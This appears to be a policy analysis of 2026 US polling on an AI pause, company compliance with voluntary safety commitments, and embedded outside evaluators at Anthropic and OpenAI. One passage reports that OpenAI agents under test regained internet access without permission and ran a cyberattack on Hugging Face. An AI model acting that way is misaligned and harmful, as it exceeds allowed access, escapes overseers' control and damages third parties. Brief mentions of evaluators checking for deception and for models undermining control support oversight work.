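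Frequent AI users were no more opposed to a pause than other people. In an August survey by Just Capital (2026), 78% of people who used AI a few times a week supported a pause, while less frequent users were more often unsure. Of all Americans surveyed, 55% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models. People aren't very good at predicting their own reactions, so this is better evidence that the idea appealed to them than that a pause would actually increase trust.

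Views of AI had also been getting worse for months. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor.

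Before that increase, attitudes in the Gallup and Bentley polls had improved for two years after the 2023 pause letter and statement on extinction risk. If those warnings alarmed the public, something else outweighed the alarm. People may have become more comfortable with AI as they started to use chatbots. Nobody can say how worried people would have been without the warnings, because the polls have no comparison group of Americans who never heard them.

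Polls also show little sign that official promises reassured people. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. These figures would probably have fallen if the White House commitments of 2023 had persuaded many voters that somebody was dealing with the problem. They might have risen even more without the commitments, but the pledges hadn't satisfied most of the public.

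People may also discount what AI companies say because they don't trust the companies. Semafor reports that only 27% of respondents trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. Distrust could weaken a chief executive's promise more than a call for regulation, since people don't have to trust a company to agree that someone should supervise it.

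### The polls of September 2026

Two news organisations published polls soon after the calls for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

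Other pollsters had asked similar questions earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and YouGov asked twice in the spring.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Democrats saying too fast | Republicans saying too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | not given | not given |
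| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | 77% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 71% | 66% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 76% | 54% |

Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in Pew's poll, 71% and 74% in YouGov's two polls, and 65% in AP-NORC's. On that measure, concern about the pace was lower after the calls for a slowdown than before them. The shares of all respondents seem unchanged at first sight, but they aren't quite comparable, because 16% of people in Pew's poll and about 12% in YouGov's second poll gave no opinion, while nearly everyone in YouGov's first poll and AP-NORC's gave one.

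We can't conclude from this that the calls backfired, because the pollsters worded the question and recruited participants differently, and either difference could account for several points. YouGov's own figure fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks, after it changed the question slightly. Even if AP-NORC had asked an identical question just before the calls, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 4 points between two polls of that size. A small increase could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a large one would probably have been visible.

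YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, reports a rise in concern. Given the timing, company leaders' statements are a possible cause. But concern had been increasing since before the spring, and other alarming news appeared that month, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Comparing concern before and after Amodei's essay can't separate the essay's effect from the effects of other news or of whatever prompted him to write it.

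The change in the gap between the parties is more suggestive. In early May, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. In late September they were 22 points more likely, almost entirely because a smaller share of Republicans said so. Between the two polls, Trump publicly opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. This is the pattern we would expect if Republicans took their cue from him. A general difference between the pollsters would not produce it unless that difference affected Republicans more.

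Something other than Trump's statements might explain the Republican figure in AP-NORC's poll. Pollsters differ, for example, in whether they count independents who lean towards a party as members of it. The parties had also disagreed on some AI questions well before September. In a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted in February and March, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 77% of Democrats, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. On the bill to pause advanced AI, by contrast, Data for Progress found a gap of only 9 points just before the calls. If AP-NORC asked its question again after Trump had changed his position or stopped talking about AI for a few months, the Republican figure would be better evidence of his influence.

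Even if Trump persuaded some Republicans, 54% of them still thought AI was developing too fast. Only 31% of all adults approved of his handling of AI, and neither party had much of an advantage, with 23% trusting the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Views of AI may be less tied to party than views of older issues. In the Annenberg survey, 24% of people thought Kamala Harris and Trump would have done about equally well on AI, compared with 7% on immigration. A leader who takes up the issue may therefore still be able to win many people over, or put them off.

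AP-NORC finished its interviews the day before Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord, so its poll can't show what the public thought of the accord. It would be a useful baseline for a later poll with the same questions.

### What people think others believe about AI

All of these polls measure personal attitudes. No published survey seems to ask Americans how many other Americans want AI to slow down. This is a serious gap, because in the studies of both court rulings, a perceived norm changed while attitudes stayed nearly the same. Even if answers to the question about pace are steady, people's beliefs about what their neighbours want may have changed a lot or not at all.

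If people already know that about two thirds of the country thinks AI is moving too fast, a leader who says so tells them nothing new. If they think only a third does, they may be keeping quiet because they underestimate how many others agree with them, as the Saudi husbands did with other men's approval of women working. In that case a president's statement, or even a well-publicised poll, could make them more willing to raise the subject with a candidate or an employer.

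Pollsters could test this fairly cheaply by showing a random half of their participants a real statement by Amodei or Trump, then asking everyone for their own view and for a guess about how many people out of 100 share it. If the statement raised the average guess from 40 to 50 but left personal support for a slowdown at 64%, it would have changed people's beliefs about public opinion but not their own opinions, as in 2015. If a statement by Trump lowered Republicans' own support but left their guesses alone, it would be working as an elite cue, and correcting people's beliefs about public opinion would do little to reverse the drop in support.

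## Did AI developers do what they promised governments?

Two sets of promises to governments are old enough to check. Companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, and companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The White House Accord of September 2026 is two months old, so there is little to measure yet.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more (including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir) in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks with governments and one another, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers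 a model learns in training, because a thief who had them could run the model. The remaining promises were to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change.

The wording was often loose, so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. The promise about model weights became three indicators, which covered whether the company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by 31 December 2024, giving 1 if they found enough evidence and 0 if they didn't. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Since two people using the same criteria disagreed about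 a quarter of the time, a company accused of breaking one of these promises will often have grounds to dispute it.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Some of the low scorers develop few models of their own, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them. The four frontier developers that had signed (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) averaged 77%.

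Scores also varied widely between promises. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies without audio or image models automatically got full marks. Companies with such models averaged 84%. The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17% for securing model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on model weights, and none met all three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies, however, had reported what their models could do, which also advertises them.

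### Undisclosed compliance and the missing comparison

The 17% for model weights measures what companies disclosed, so it doesn't show that most of them left their weights unguarded. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence of compliance. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it scored zero, the same as one that didn't protect them at all. Companies also have good reasons to say little, since a detailed description of their defences might help a thief.

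This makes the scores a poor test of whether companies keep only the promises that outsiders can check. Promises that are hard to check scored lower, as the sceptics would expect, but a method that relies on public documents would produce that gap even if the companies had kept every promise equally well.

Secrecy is less likely to explain the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because companies have to tell outsiders about a reward for it to encourage reports. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, while those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that programmes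 with these gaps arguably complied.

The scores can also make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company was doing other things that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The indicators are also yes-or-no, so a company gets the same point for a rushed test as for a thorough one. OpenAI, for example, rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites.

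The study also does not show what the companies would have done without signing, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only at one date. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with less than 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The first group had only two months longer to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better fit how those companies already did business. Inflection, which was in the first group, scored only 37%.

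The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on safety. The forum may have helped them comply, or they may just have the most safety staff. Scoring the same companies' publications from before July 2023 would at least show which practices were new.

### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so this part of the promise is much easier to assess than the security of model weights.

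METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March 2025, from all five frontier developers and from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. Six signatories had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. So 60% of the signatories had done what they promised.

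As of December 2025, METR still counted the same twelve frameworks, and the same six companies were missing from its list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the Seoul commitments can explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Still, those nine companies all wrote the same rather unusual kind of document within ten months of promising to, which is better evidence that a promise changed behaviour than anything in the White House scores. The deadline may have helped, since none of the six companies that missed it published a framework in the following nine months.

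The index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. It covers nine companies, seven of which signed. Five of those seven have published a framework, while the two that didn't sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have not. But both are Chinese, and so is Z.ai, which signed but hasn't published a framework, so differences between countries may matter more than signing.

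### What the frameworks contain

The companies that published frameworks didn't all promise the same things. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many included each common element.

| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
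| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. This didn't necessarily break the Seoul promise, which let companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. Most of the frameworks were about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere's was about more familiar harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

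Even companies worried about the same dangers set different thresholds for severe harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no figures. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's definition but not OpenAI's, unless it also caused many grave injuries or enormous economic damage.

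Several frameworks also leave it unclear who could stop a dangerous model. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI doesn't name anyone with the authority to decide. The index's reviewers graded the frameworks of the five frontier developers from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The grades are therefore best read as informed opinion, but anyone can check the descriptions of the frameworks against their text.

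Mistral, which got the lowest overall grade, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and the other three as in progress, but acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. Anthropic provides one of the clearer examples of a framework changing what a company did. In a February post, Anthropic (2026) says it developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to meet its own standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account, though the filters exist and cost it money.

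### After the change of government

In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the White House, and his administration rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The next month, the United States refused to sign the closing statement at the Paris AI summit. Biden's administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it was no longer in office to do so. However, Wang and colleagues note that the companies' 2023 commitments "were not undone".

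If the companies were keeping their promises mainly to please the government, they should have started to neglect them in 2025. Wang and colleagues' evidence stops three weeks before the inauguration, so the White House scores don't cover that period. The frameworks are better evidence of whether they did.

Companies kept publishing and revising their safety frameworks. All twelve companies were still on METR's list in December 2025. OpenAI issued a new version in April 2025, and xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework by August. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still documenting tests for dangerous capabilities, using outside testers and paying for reports of flaws, as they had promised in 2023.

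By 2026, however, some jurisdictions had begun to require safety frameworks by law, and the institute connects that year's fuller versions with approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. The revisions of early 2025 are therefore better evidence of whether companies keep voluntary promises, although companies could already see the European rules coming. They also had customers, staff and other governments to consider, so the change of US president removed only one source of pressure to keep their promises.

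The promises that companies weakened were mostly ones that would have required them to stop or turn down work. Some of these promises were not made to governments, but they help show when a company will give up a public pledge.

### Google and military work

In February 2025, about two weeks after the inauguration, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the new principles in a company blog post, citing a global competition for leadership in AI and saying that democracies should lead in AI. They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together, including on national security.

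The timing fits the change of government, but Google also had rivals to consider. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had also banned military uses, reversed course between 2024 and 2026. A military contract that one company refuses can go to another, so each had more reason to drop its ban once the others were dropping theirs. Google's own staff were the most likely to punish it. The index mentions dissent at Google DeepMind over military contracts, but this evidently wasn't enough to make the company keep its pledge.

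Anthropic kept some limits on military use of its model even though this lost it a contract. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is evidence against the view that companies always give way to commercial pressure or to the government of the day. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic would have lost researchers and its reputation for caution by agreeing.

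A narrow limit is also easier to keep. Interviewers later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If the chief executive doesn't know how the military used the model, outsiders are unlikely to be able to check whether the use stayed within those limits.

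### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready in time. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that doesn't include the commitment to pause.

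Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

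Anthropic also argued that less careful companies would take the lead if it slowed down alone, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. As in the game with two developers, slowing down alone makes no sense for a company that expects its rivals to race. It is unclear from this argument whether Anthropic would pause if it were sure that its rivals would too.

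The old promise was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to October 2024, so Anthropic had begun to make its promise more conditional before Trump won the election.

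Anthropic kept some of its commitments. It left its existing safeguards in place and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. An outside reviewer still checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The stronger safeguards it once promised to adopt are now mostly recommendations to the whole industry.

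Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They would rather a company admit that it won't keep a promise than leave the promise in place and ignore it. But they also recognise that Anthropic now has less to lose by releasing a model without the safeguards it had promised. Under the old policy, doing so would have attracted intense scrutiny. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic now releases such a model along with a report calling the industry's risks unacceptable.

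In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He also complains that the company changed some earlier requirements when they became inconvenient.

### The retreat at other companies

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, because it published the framework six months after Anthropic broadened its own escape clause, though ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

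These changes also affect a promise to governments, because all four companies had agreed at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. They haven't necessarily broken that promise, since a company would do so only by going ahead with a model that had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. But companies set their own thresholds, so a company can avoid breaking the promise by moving the threshold first. A breach would also be hard to detect when test results are too ambiguous to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic says of its own tests.

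The companies still say they might pause under the right conditions. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. No company has promised to go first. A company that follows norms in Bicchieri's sense would make this kind of offer, but so would one that expected never to have to act on it.

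### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

If companies face consequences for dropping a promise, Anthropic should have faced some for what it did in February. The most prominent attempt to penalise it came nine months later. On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction risk.

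*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced in a long public post. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition behind the statement rare. Its members include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl.

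The signatories also include people who want very different things from AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. An accelerationist is unlikely to be angry that Anthropic no longer promises to pause. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who also signed, had been calling for a halt to the race since 2023. This is an audience cost only if Anthropic lost support it once had, and it probably never had much from either group.

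Investors didn't seem to mind the statement. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, even though US stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company's market value had fallen by the end of November, but share prices in general were so weak that there is no good reason to blame the statement.

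The people most likely to punish Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause are those who joined, advised or defended the company because they believed it would be careful. Shareholders lose money if a company stops selling its best model, so some of them may have welcomed the change. The share price would therefore be a poor measure of how much dropping the promise hurt Anthropic.

There is some evidence that Anthropic is losing support among people in AI safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that prominent people in the field, which had long been sympathetic to the company, openly broke with it before the share sale. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over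 safety concerns.

The statement can't have caused most of this. Coxon resigned two months before it came out, and the protesters were objecting to what Anthropic was building, so they might have protested even if it had kept the promise to pause. It would be more reasonable to see the statement itself as part of the harm Anthropic has suffered from several decisions, including the one in February. So far it seems to have lost mainly goodwill. Anthropic told Nolan that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

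The coalition chose Anthropic even though it had received the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index in July, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from promises to pause. The introduction to the statement explains the choice by saying that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". If critics punish only the company that has promised the most, other executives may decide that it is safer to promise very little.

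Whether Anthropic has lost anything more serious will depend mostly on its staff. It has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan, so it can easily survive one resignation. But if many safety researchers turned down its offers or left, and gave the dropped promise as their reason, that would hurt the company, and its rivals would notice too.

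## How a commitment spreads to other developers and states

Rivals may also copy a company's new commitment. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work among its staff, and OpenAI promised the same within hours. Over the next three months Anthropic did most of what it had promised and OpenAI did less. The other frontier developers have done little that outsiders can see.

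### From the employees' statement to Amodei's essay

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 addressed their request to the US government, not to their employers. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole industry. They asked for help developing those tools, not for an immediate slowdown.

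That summer, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when a group of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, the agents regained internet access without permission and carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend-long cyberattack.

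Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, borrowing its central phrase from the employees' statement. He wanted to slow down for two reasons, the attack and AI's growing role in building its successors. The attack had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

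His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Other company heads quickly supported him. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed the same day, promising that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hassabis and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had posted in support of embedded evaluators by 18 September.

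These posts took little effort to write, and some of the people who posted them had other reasons to be supportive. Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, for example. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. The support from rivals is some evidence against this accusation, because they had little reason to back a plan that would mainly help a competitor. But all the large companies might gain if the plan led to rules that smaller ones couldn't afford to follow.

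### A broader but weaker promise at the White House

Seventeen days after the essay, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended part of Anthropic's commitment to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, as well as OpenAI. Mascellino reports that the companies promised internal controls and outside checks, and agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord has no legal force, but the companies committed to its measures anyway. According to its text, turning those measures into law may eventually make sense.

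The accord also requires much less outside evaluation than Amodei asked for. He wanted evaluators to have ongoing access similar to that of employees, to check whether a company followed its own safety practices, and to report incidents. Under the accord, a company needs only an "external auditor or evaluator" to assess its controls. An accounting firm that visited for two weeks a year could arguably meet that standard. More companies have therefore promised some outside evaluation, but most haven't promised the kind that Anthropic did.

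### What Anthropic gave its evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the September promise and the accord. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

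METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models work. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what it removed.

Some of this cooperation predates the promise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. Anthropic was therefore expanding an existing relationship, which is easier than giving access to an organization it has not worked with.

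METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this awkward finding about a company that had given it access, which is some evidence that its evaluators are independent.

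METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that some is missing.

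That explanation is reasonable, but it reveals a difficulty for pacing. To believe that Anthropic is slowing down, a rival would want to know how fast Anthropic's research is going and what is driving it. The same information could help the rival go faster, so Anthropic is likely to withhold the most convincing details, and rivals will have to trust METR's summary.

### What OpenAI gave its assessors

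OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run.
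- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site for six weeks.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions that embedded evaluation must meet to be credible. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed it on 18 September. The table compares the five conditions with what Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged.

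| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they publish | METR publishes its own findings; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators cover different risks | METR has the deepest access; SecureBio and Accenture have less | Four organisations, each with its own subject |
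| Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories; METR can criticise them | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Companies can't retaliate against evaluators | METR has published an awkward finding and still works there | Too early to tell |
| Access matches that of senior staff | Similar tools to Anthropic's own risk assessors; staff can talk freely | Access depends on the project; restrictions on talking to staff |

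Neither company clearly meets every condition. The forum's letter allows temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, so Anthropic's compliance depends partly on whether it eventually lets METR publish the missing evidence. OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations at the deepest level of access compared with one for Anthropic, but its biggest shortfall is on access.

### Did OpenAI deliver less than Altman promised?

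In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". AI safety researchers told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the November arrangements fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might have shown what employees were worried about.

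Under Apollo's rules, for example, OpenAI approves a list of employees the evaluators can speak with. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

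These rules could discourage the people with the most to report. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation. The right to report a refusal is valuable only if the engineer has talked to Apollo.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI was right that the industry hadn't agreed on any standards, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted them.

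The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord's terms but not Altman's. A company that has made two promises about the same thing can choose to be measured against the weaker one. A government that brings companies together to sign a modest commitment may therefore weaken a stronger one that some of them have already made.

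Mowshowitz also welcomes the programme because the organisations are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, which seems fair. Before September, OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators on particular projects, and Apollo had tested some of its methods for preventing deceptive behaviour. By the end of November, OpenAI had agreed to let people from several such organisations work inside the company, with the right to publish. The commitment did spread, but in a much reduced form.

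The evaluators probably had limited power to ask for more. Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of Transluce, had signed the letter that called for the same access as highly privileged employees. Two months later, Transluce accepted a six-week pilot. An evaluator that insists on every condition may get no access, especially if the company can invite someone less demanding.

### The companies that haven't followed

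Hassabis, Nadella and Musk all supported embedded evaluators in September, but their companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, don't seem to have published terms for admitting any, and neither does Meta. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have promised an outside auditor or evaluator under the accord, which Microsoft didn't sign. These companies may be negotiating in private, since OpenAI took nine weeks to reach its own agreements.

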